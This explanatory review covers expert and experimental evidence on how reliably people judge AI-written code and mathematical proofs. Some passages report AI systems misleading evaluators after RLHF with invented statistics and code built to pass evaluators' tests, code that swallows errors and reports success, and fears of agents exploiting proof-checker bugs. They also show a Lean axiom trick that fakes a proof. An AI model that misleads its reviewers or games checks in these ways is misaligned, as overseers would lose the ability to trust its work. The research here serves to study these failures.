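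Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six current agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task described what the software should do without mentioning security. The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but it both worked and was secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. The figures imply that about 72% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions were vulnerable. Some of the researchers belong to the team that develops Qwen, one of the models tested, which ranked in the middle.

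Wu and colleagues do not compare agents with human programmers. They chose places where the original software had a vulnerability, so by design the original code would have failed every security test. The rates therefore describe how agents do on difficult cases and are weak evidence about ordinary code. The differences between weaknesses are more informative.

| Weakness | Working and secure, six agents together | What the code has to do |
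|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% | Check sizes and limits before using memory |
| File paths | 24.3% | Keep file names inside the intended folder |
| Injection | 23.9% | Stop a user's text from running as a command |
| Deserialization | 19.0% | Refuse to build arbitrary objects from uploaded data |
| Access control | 18.3% | Check who may do what |
| Input validation | 14.6% | Reject unacceptable input |
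| Server-side request forgery | 2.4% | Refuse to fetch forbidden addresses for a user |
| Information exposure | 0.7% | Withhold private data |

Agents did best where the safeguard is part of ordinary careful programming, such as a size check, and worst where it depends on a policy that nobody had stated, such as which data to keep private. Tidy, careful-looking code might therefore still be a mild sign of memory safety. It is unlikely to help reviewers judge whether the last two weaknesses are present, because the fault there is a missing rule and every line that was written may be correct.

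The deserialization tasks provide a good example of code that reads cleanly and is unsafe. The model Kimi-K3 had to write a Java service that imports archives of settings in YAML, a common text format. Reduced to its core, its solution looks like this:

```java
Map<String, Object> readEntry(String text) {
    return new Yaml().load(text);
}
```

The code is short and conventional, and it reads ordinary files correctly. But by default, this YAML library also creates objects from Java classes named in the file's tags. Someone who uploads a malicious file can therefore make the server create objects of their choosing, which can let them run their own code. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol avoided the problem by passing the library a `SafeConstructor`, which accepts only plain data. Kimi-K3's version passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. A reviewer can't spot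 the difference from the code's style and has to know how the library works.

Security experts on the team also examined 20 failed attempts by each agent. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced well-known open-source code from memory, including its vulnerability. Such code would look familiar to an experienced reviewer, much like the copied `maxChunkSize` line. GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote security checks that the program never called, and some of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's validation did nothing useful, though at a glance both look like evidence of care.

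Reviewers of code from a recent agent may learn something about its security by asking whether the user requested secure code. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence requesting it, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three of four agents, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most solutions were still insecure or broken. Blain and Noiseux saw a gain of only 4 points when they gave similar instructions to older models.

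### Code that hides its own failures

Programs signal many errors by raising an exception, which stops the program unless some part of the code catches it. Code that catches an exception and does nothing about it "swallows" the error. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) illustrates this with a function that tries to save data and returns the status "ok" whether or not the save worked. The `try` and `except` blocks make the function look more careful than a version that crashes, but a crash would reveal that the save had failed.

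Parris argues that training encourages this because human raters penalise a crash more than a plausible wrong result, a version of the earlier argument about rewards for answers that look right. He did not test this explanation, but lists as future work the comparison it would require, between versions of a model with and without training on human ratings.

He measured how often certain patterns occur, using a scanner he had built to compare 955 files from AI-written contributions with 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. The AI files averaged 0.435 high-severity findings per file, and the human files averaged 0.242. The AI files had the higher average in each of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

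The difference was largest in exception handling, with 263 failures in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. Other forms of silent failure were about equally common in both. Return values that don't clearly distinguish "nothing found" from "something went wrong" appeared 30 times in AI files and 32 times in human ones, and scattered fallback behaviour appeared 33 and 35 times. Parris's breakdown by type for this comparison doesn't include his own example of reporting success after a failure. There is therefore some evidence that AI-written code swallows exceptions more often than human-written code, but little that it returns optimistic values more often.

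The files also came from different projects, and Parris did not match them by purpose. A few files can strongly affect such averages. In his pilot study, one human-written file accounted for 22 of the 32 severe findings in human TypeScript. Some exceptions are also safe to ignore, but a scanner can't always identify them.

In the matched functions, the frequency of missing or faulty checks seems to vary by model. DeepSeek-Coder's C code drew 22,698 warnings about such checks, including 17,010 for failing to check whether a called function had succeeded. Human C code and that of the other two models each drew between 4,360 and 7,583 warnings. In Python, the security scanner flagged poor handling of unusual conditions far more often in human code (13,157 findings) than in ChatGPT's (1,539), although it rated most of these as minor.

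### Invented packages

A model can also invent the name of a software package, much as it invents a reference. Programs usually begin by listing the packages they need, and an invented name can follow the usual conventions and fit the task. Improta and colleagues mention invented packages as an error developers have not learned to expect, but they report no count, and a comparison of single functions is poorly suited to finding such errors.

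An invented package is easier to catch than an invented citation, because the installation normally fails when a package doesn't exist. But if an attacker has guessed the name and published a malicious package under it, the installation succeeds and the running program gives false reassurance. A reviewer can look the name up in the package registry, but she also has to check who published the package and when.

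### Length, complexity and tests as cues

Reviewers often treat long, tangled functions as risky. Improta and colleagues tested this separately for each author, human or AI. Longer samples had more quality warnings for every author in every language, with correlations of up to 0.55 in human code and 0.54 in DeepSeek-Coder's. Complexity added little once they adjusted for length. In human Java code, for example, the adjustment reduced the correlation between the number of branches and the number of warnings from about 0.49 to 0.13.

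Length therefore seems to work as a cue for both kinds of code, because longer code has more room for mistakes. Complexity added little as a cue beyond length, even in human-written code. In DeepSeek-Coder's Python and Java, simpler code had more design warnings at a given length, because the model produced so much empty scaffolding. None of the measures of structure predicted security findings well for any author, and no correlation was stronger than 0.21 after the adjustment.

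Some teams use a "maintainability index", which combines length and complexity into one score. The models' code scored 7 to 10 points higher than human code in all three languages. Improta and colleagues attribute this to the models' shorter functions, which automatically score better. A team that used the index to decide which code to review would send more of the human code to reviewers, even in Java, where the models' code had more security findings.

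Tests are a more direct sign of correctness, but they cover only what their author thought of. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks for the YAML importer and fixed a bug they revealed, but the importer was still vulnerable. Effort generally didn't predict security either, since agents took about as many steps to produce a working but vulnerable solution as a secure one. The exceptions were two models on the largest tasks.

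AI-written tests catch some errors. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) records the development of a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote entirely, along with a test suite of similar length. In 14.3% of the steps where Claude generated code, the code contained an error that its own tests later caught. Studies of finished code would not count these errors, because they never reached the saved versions of the program. The figure doesn't show how many errors the tests missed, and there is no human-written version to compare it with. Leith studied a single project, so he could not compare well-tested AI code with poorly tested AI code. A reviewer would need that comparison before treating a large test suite as a sign of fewer faults.

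## What expert graders found in AI-written proofs

Reviewers can run a program to see what it does, but they have to read a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. So most of what we know about faults in AI-written proofs comes from experts who read them closely. Since 2026, proof assistants have also checked some very large ones.

### What mathematicians noticed first

Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly, but that "AI has broken that signal." He said the models are much better at sounding right than at being right, and warned that people might accept their arguments because they look rigorous.

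First Proof tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions have not been published. Its first batch, in February 2026, consisted of ten lemmas, intermediate results used to prove larger theorems. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google DeepMind's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

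According to the article, models typically go wrong by citing a real result as if it were stronger than it is, or by making a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, described a reader's reaction: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Reviewers normally assume that an author who uses advanced vocabulary with ease has mastered the basics, so they don't check them. Abouzaid's remark suggests that this assumption is unsafe with a model.

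These comments are about systems from early 2026 or earlier. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of preprints that solved open problems, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses within days. Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in two solutions that he found "deeply creative". The hosts had asked for gut feelings, and few people could have checked much in two days. We can't tell from either set of comments how often the proofs were wrong.

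### The second First Proof batch

Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some of the first-batch solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". For the second batch, they recruited referees and ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians contributed ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve them without help. They produced 39 solutions rather than 40 because a technical failure left one system without an answer to one problem.

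Thirty experts, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days to grade the solutions. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names to hide which system had written them, and at least two referees reported on each. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that journals typically take half a year or more to review a proof. In the same article, the organiser Lauren Williams calls grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

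Referees gave each solution one of four verdicts. When a solution contained an error, the verdict was minor revisions if the referee trusted another expert to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction, and major revisions or rejection if not. The table counts the editors' final decisions.

| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
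| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Flawless solutions and those needing only minor revisions counted as passes. By that standard, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems.

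The referees knew that a machine had written everything they read, and the organisers told them to give correctness the most weight. The results are therefore good evidence about the faults in the proofs, but they don't show what a busy journal referee would have accepted. There was also no independent answer to check the referees against, so an error that all of a solution's referees missed would count as correct mathematics.

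### Where the referees disagreed

When referees disagreed, it was mostly about how serious a gap was. The editors' summaries describe no case in which one referee passed a solution and another rejected it. On ProofCouncil's answer to the first problem, for instance, one referee asked for minor revisions, while the other found it essentially flawless apart from an overview that was "at best misleading" but not used in the argument.

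ProofCouncil's answer to the eighth problem, about structures called matroids, depended on a fact that was supposedly in the literature. One of the cited works proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on the gap and concluded that the fact was probably true but that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. All three referees recommended major revisions to ChatGPT's answer to the tenth problem, but one placed it between major revisions and rejection because the main technical result had no proof.

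The graders agreed more than one might expect of people judging unfamiliar arguments in two days. But they were in the same building and could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, so their verdicts may not have been fully independent. Scientific American calls the pass mark "somewhat murky" and puts the number of solved problems at six or seven.

### Detailed routine steps and missing hard ones

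Referees repeatedly complained that the systems worked through routine parts of an argument in great detail and then hurried over the hardest step. Sometimes the solution attributed that step to "standard arguments", and sometimes it cited a paper that did not contain the result.

In an extreme case, ChatGPT answered the fourth problem by quoting a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such statement. Assuming the theorem made the rest of the proof trivial.

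The fifth problem was harder to grade. It concerned the long-run behaviour of a random process, and the proof needed a property to hold at every starting point. ChatGPT correctly identified this as the "key point", but then cited a theorem that guarantees the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a negligible set of points. The editors note that a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error.

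Nine of the 22 failed solutions used a false, irrelevant or insufficient citation in place of a key step or definition, according to a count from the editors' summaries. Many of the sources were real, so a reviewer who checked only whether they existed, as with the fabricated references discussed earlier, would find nothing wrong.

Missing citations were a poorer guide to errors. At least eight of the 17 passing solutions did not credit work that they relied on or closely followed. ProofCouncil's answer to the second problem was correct, but it adapted parts of a recent paper by Richard Schwartz line by line, including its labels, without crediting it, which is a serious breach of academic norms.

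Excessive detail on easy steps was not a reliable sign of error either, though Aaronson's list includes wasting space on standard material. Moonshot's correct answer to the ninth problem justified a line by noting that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. All four systems solved the seventh problem, and all four explained standard facts at more length than necessary. Models still "emphasize the wrong things", as Tao put it, but they do so in correct proofs too. A thin argument at the hard step is a better sign of error, provided the reviewer knows which step is hard.

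Some of the failures were easy to spot. In about six of the 19 rejected solutions, the model wrote that the proof was incomplete or gave some sign of having detected a problem. A quick calculation was enough to find the error in another, Momus's answer to the fourth problem, which began with two inequalities about boxes in four dimensions. A referee pointed out that multiplying every length by c multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. Doubling the lengths, for example, multiplies one side by 16 and the other by 32, so neither inequality can hold at every size. A check like this takes a minute and works equally well however polished the text is.

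### A short proof that reads well

The following invented proof has the same kind of fault as ChatGPT's answer to the fifth problem, in much simpler mathematics.

Claim: if f is a continuous, nonnegative function on [0, ∞) and the total area under its graph is finite, then f(x) tends to 0 as x grows.

> Let F(x) be the area under f between 0 and x. For x < y, the difference F(y) − F(x) is the area between x and y, which is not negative, so F never decreases. F is also bounded above by the total area, which is finite by assumption. A bounded function that never decreases has a finite limit, so F(x) converges. Since f is continuous, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives F′(x) = f(x). By Barbălat's lemma, the derivative of a function with a finite limit tends to 0. Hence f(x) tends to 0.

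Every sentence in the proof before Barbălat's lemma is correct, and most of them justify things that a mathematician would take for granted. The lemma is real, but it requires the derivative to be uniformly continuous, which roughly means that the derivative can't change by a fixed amount over ever shorter distances. The proof leaves this condition out, and the claim is false without it.

To see why, let f be zero except for a triangular spike at each positive whole number n. The spike at n has height 1 and a base of width 1/2ⁿ, so its area is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The total area is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2. Yet f(n) = 1 at every positive whole number, so f does not tend to 0. The spikes get steeper without bound, which the missing condition rules out.

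The calculations are correct and the lemma exists, so checking those won't reveal the error. To find it, a reviewer has to compare the lemma's actual wording with the version in the proof or test the claim on an awkward example, and the proof's style gives her no reason to do either.

### Writing quality within one model

In the second batch, the editors commented on the writing in six of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions, which allows a very small comparison of neat and untidy work from one model.

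| Problem | The writing | The mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1, computability | Good, perhaps slightly above typical human solutions | Correct |
| 2, geometry | A little better than Moonshot's | Correct, with one wrong attribution |
| 6, lattices | "Not well written", with the concepts stripped out | Correct |
| 7, topology | Among the two best written, though hard to verify | Correct |
| 8, matroids | Generally lucid and readable | Rejected: the crucial step was missing |
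| 9, combinatorics | Mostly well written | Correct |

The badly written solution was right, and one of the five better-written ones was wrong. Six solutions are far too few to estimate a correlation, and the referees may have judged the style more kindly when they liked the mathematics. The four solutions outside this group of six all failed, and the editors' summaries don't mention their prose.

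Across systems, awkward writing was a better guide. Momus wrote sentences the referees could not parse and used words such as "strictly" and "exactly" in odd places, and only one of its ten solutions passed. But that solution, to the seventh problem, also had strange phrasing, such as "it structurally mandates". Style seems to have been a better sign of which system wrote a solution than of whether the solution was right. Momus may also have done worse than it should have, since its developers say timeouts or similar errors corrupted the run.

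### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems in October 2026. This time, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a paper about another AI system that tried the same problems, summarises the scoring. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four and Anthropic's Siege three, while Humanize, which uses an open-weight model, solved none.

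The writing had not improved as much as the mathematics. First Proof (2026) reports in its results announcement that a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. Since ProofCouncil got only one problem wrong, a referee who rejected those answers for their writing would have been mistaken at least two-thirds of the time. Likewise, only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so at least three of its seven correct solutions lacked them.

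Negative scores also encouraged systems to leave problems unanswered. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting is worthwhile only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right, so the fact that it submitted an answer was not strong evidence that the answer was correct.

### Correct work marked wrong

Under the second-batch rules, referees could not rate a comprehensible, correct solution below minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations. Without that rule, several correct solutions might have failed. Moonshot's answer to the seventh problem was correct, but all the referees agreed that it fell short of publication standards. It was far too long and used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. One referee called it "least like a mathematician".

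Moonshot's answer to the sixth problem was essentially flawless, but one referee warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". A referee who understandably gave up on checking it would have rejected a correct proof.

Graders can also reject a solution because it differs from the one they expect. The ninth problem asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, meaning a collection of objects that the numbers count. ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT each found a different interpretation, and none matched the human solution. All three passed, but a grader who used the human solution as an answer key could have marked them wrong.

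The reference answer can itself be wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists audited cases in their own subfields from published physics tests. They first checked that the question was well posed and the reference answer correct, then decided whether the model had made a mistake or the grader had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. Some questions had no definite answer because a boundary condition was missing. With these errors corrected, the best models came close to the maximum score on leading tests. The more often a model is right, the more likely it is that a disagreement with the reference answer is due to an error in that answer.

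*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives an example from the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of difficult questions. Calculating how long a material withstands repeated stress requires assuming a maximum number of cycles. The answer key uses 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard, and a model that uses it gets no credit. Final answers like this one are easier to grade than proofs, but a referee who reads the whole argument can at least see which convention the author chose.

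### AI systems as graders

Refereeing on this scale is expensive, so researchers often have one model grade another's proofs. *QEDBench* (2026) compares such grades with those of human experts on university-level mathematics. Four AI judges inflated the average score by up to 0.18, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.36, the last being Llama 4 Maverick. Human graders gave Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs an average of 0.91 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs in discrete mathematics an average of 0.63, a difference of 0.28, which is smaller than Llama 4 Maverick's maximum inflation.

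Generous grading leads to misses, but we can't tell from an average whether the cause is a lax criterion or low sensitivity. These models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

Some automated grading doesn't examine the proof. When the developers of the system Ansatz tried it on the third batch, a second language model graded its results by comparing them with the published answers. Their paper, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, states that these grades are not reviews of the proofs.

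### What a proof assistant settles

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that in a formal proof, a computer checks every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. If the proof in the invented example were written in Lean, it would fail at Barbălat's lemma, because the author would have to supply the missing condition before using the lemma.

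A proof's style and length don't affect whether the kernel accepts it. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second without stopping would take about 197 days. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day. One proof isn't enough to estimate how often very long proofs are right, but it shows that a proof can be too long for anyone to read and still be correct.

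The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls a short spike in 2026 of bugs that AI models helped find in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being explicitly asked to. He responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. It was one of several independent programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

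### What it leaves to people

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, warns readers to carry out some tests before they trust AI-generated Lean code. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied the four criteria from that post:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
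2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not another.
4. The proof is valid.

Programs can handle most of this, but only a person who understands the mathematics can judge whether the formal statement has the intended meaning. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted a statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The community put that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. A new theorem seldom has an already vetted statement, so a translation error, like the zero in the earlier example of Fermat's last theorem, is harder to rule out.

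Tao pointed out another danger in February 2026: the code may add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. This short program "proves" anything at all:

```lean
axiom shortcut : (1 : Nat) = 2

theorem anything (P : Prop) : P :=
  absurd shortcut (by decide)
```

The first line assumes that 1 equals 2. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts the theorem as valid given that assumption. The command `#print axioms anything` reveals the assumption by listing `shortcut`. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports that when he ran the same command on the Riemann proof, it listed only Lean's three standard axioms. A reviewer can run this test quickly without understanding the proof.

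Nobody had checked OpenAI's October preprints as thoroughly. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems four days after the release, 42% of them with a complete Lean certificate. No one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, and Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal at the frontier of mathematics. According to Xena, the withdrawn papers had no Lean code, and the withdrawals were caused by a sign error, which can be a single character long.

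"Checked in Lean" is therefore also a cue, and its value depends on what was checked. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes a passage in which Xena estimates that for around 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code (about 13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results. A reader who assumed that it did would have trusted the proof of the conjecture even though the Lean code did not check it.

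## Experiments on people and AI systems as reviewers

The First Proof referees knew that a machine had written every solution they graded, and nobody controlled how well the solutions were written. An experiment could control both authorship and polish. The most direct test of whether polish misleads reviewers would take sound and faulty work by people and by a model, present each piece in a neat and an untidy version, and record which of the eight combinations reviewers accept. Reviewers who had adjusted to machine authors would give polish less weight in the model's work, while those who had not would accept too many neat, faulty pieces regardless of who wrote them.

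No published experiment appears to have crossed author, polish and correctness in this way. Researchers have varied one or two at a time, most often by changing only what reviewers believe about the author.

### Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of code changes and accept or reject a proposed revision, a small edit offered in reply to a reviewer's comment. The code was either simple or complex, the revision was either correct or wrong, and a label attributed it to a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but complexity did: participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex.

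Butler and colleagues' experiment on Microsoft engineers likewise found no bias from disclosing AI use. But the average effect could also be near zero if some reviewers became stricter and others more lenient.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers react differently to work labelled as AI-generated. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People wrote all the code before ChatGPT or Copilot came out, but a comment above some segments attributed them to a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI. Each segment had this comment for some participants but not for others.

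Participants looked longer at the labelled code. A six-line segment that took about 15 seconds without the label took 5 seconds more with it, and a 25-line segment took 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%. For very short or simple segments, the difference was negligible. Participants' eye jumps were as long with the label as without it, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equally thorough reading.

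In interviews, 20 of the 32 said the label had not changed what they looked for. The other 12 changed their criteria in different ways. Those with more trust in AI expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor style, while those with less trust concentrated on the logic. One game developer said that if a person had written strangely complex code, there was "probably a reason behind it", but that the same code from an AI would just look strange. A label can therefore change how a reviewer interprets a cue as well as how long she looks.

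Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra looking helped. In an earlier study they cite, people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. But in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an experiment on checking factual claims, the time people took barely correlated with their accuracy (0.10). The label came with coloured highlighting and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, so part of the effect may be unrelated to AI.

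Fourteen participants used that prompt in their reviews. Some read it as documentation, and others checked whether the code did what the prompt asked. A mismatch between the code and the prompt seems a better cue than untidy style, because it bears directly on whether the code works as intended.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how well 28 participants checked and repaired code written by GitHub Copilot in three software projects. They told only one of two randomly chosen groups where the code came from. The informed group performed better, and also searched more and had a heavier mental workload. Participants in the other group often couldn't tell from the code that a model had written it.

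The informed group also used Copilot more often, which may explain some of their advantage. Since all the code was machine-written, the experiment can't show whether the same warning would make reviewers reject sound code.

### Telling readers that a person wrote the text

Outside code, labels have had a much larger effect. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) recruited 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw all the comments under one of five conditions. People had actually written every comment with AI help.

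| What participants read about the author | Average rating of fallacious comments (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| Nothing | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84 and scored about the same under every label, so the gap between sound and fallacious comments was about 1.3 points when the label said "AI" but only about 0.5 when it said "human". The human label seems to have made participants less sensitive to the difference rather than simply more generous, since generosity should have raised the scores of sound comments too. Participants who saw either of the first two labels also finished about three minutes sooner than the others.

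Ratings with no label were close to those with the AI label, so the bias came mainly from telling people that a human had written the comment. This would matter to a journal that asks authors to certify that they wrote their papers themselves. But the participants were members of the public rating short comments, and the two experiments on code found no comparable bias. Programmers can check code more directly than readers can check an opinion.

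### Changing the wording and keeping the answer

Few experimenters have varied the surface of a text while holding its correctness fixed. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came closest in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They had a model explain each of its answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions in nine ways, combining three lengths with three degrees of confidence. In this part of the study, 179 people estimated the probability that each answer was right.

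Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even when the extra length did not go with greater accuracy. They did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so length shifted people's criterion but not their sensitivity.

Steyvers and colleagues also showed that wording can become a useful cue. A model assigns a probability to its answer, which readers normally don't see. When the explanations sounded confident only if that probability was high, people's estimates came closer to the model's true accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They improved without changing their habits because the experimenters had made wording, a cue they already used, more reliable.

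The study covers only two aspects of polish, length and confidence. A machine wrote all the explanations, so the study doesn't compare them with human text. The participants also lacked the expertise to answer most of the multiple-choice questions themselves, and a referee who can work out the answer would probably depend less on how the explanation sounds.

A reader's general impression of a text can lead them to overlook its flaws or dismiss its sound reasoning. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), evaluators compared one AI-written piece with one human-written piece. Those who thought the AI's piece was as good or better mistook its fabricated evidence for real research data. Those who preferred the human's piece dismissed sound reasoning in the AI's piece and thought off-topic passages in the human's piece were coherent. Because the evaluators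 compared only one pair of texts, these mistakes may reflect quirks of the two pieces.

Untidy code can also cause reviewers to miss errors. Singh and colleagues predicted that people would accept more wrong revisions when the code was complex, because reviewers struggling to follow it would rely on whatever suggestion was available. If they are right, neat code makes faults easier to see, even when its neatness is no evidence that it is correct.

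### Models trained on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the earlier argument that training can reward convincing errors. They used two seven-billion-parameter models, which were small even then. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts what people will approve of.

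People judged each model's output before and after this training, without knowing which version they were judging. For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, with the model arguing for one. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues used two rewards for question answering, one that imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages and one that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because the evaluators tended to write only two or three simple ones.

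| Task and reward | Wrong judgments, before | Wrong judgments, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. On programs, evaluators spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they had not become lazier.

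The failures differed between the two tasks. In question answering, the trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access journals, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

Training removed the signs of error that these evaluators relied on. The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, but evaluators didn't take this as a warning. When they couldn't follow a program, they relied on their own tests, which the program often passed. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's, and its code was clear enough that evaluators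 could easily find the error. The trained model also made fewer of the out-of-range errors that evaluators looked for first.

There is serious doubt about how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the passages had been cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the passages. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

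They repeated the training with the general-preference reward, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, and giving both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the choice of model or other details as well as on the missing text.

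About a third of the programming prompts were also missing text, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. That would explain the unreadable programs without any pressure to mislead. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations, and their study appears to be the only replication with a newer model.

The evaluators' error rates still show that people can get worse at judging a model's work while its accuracy stays the same. But the rerun suggests that a model will often learn to answer correctly if it has the information it needs. The risk to reviewers is probably greatest on tasks too hard for the model, where a convincing wrong answer is the best it can produce. Reviewers of research-level proofs or difficult code may see many such tasks.

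### How close the experiments come

| Experiment | Author | Surface | Correctness | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Label only | Simple or complex code | Right and wrong revisions | Accepted or rejected |
| Khojah and colleagues | Label only | Same | Faults planted, detection not scored | Reviewed under eye tracking |
| Tang and colleagues | Disclosure only | Same | Not varied separately | Checked and repaired |
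| Nahar and colleagues | Label only | Same | Sound and fallacious comments | Rated the logic |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Always a model | Length and confidence | Right and wrong answers | Estimated the chance of being right |
| Wen and colleagues | Always a model | Changed by training | Right and wrong outputs | Judged correctness |

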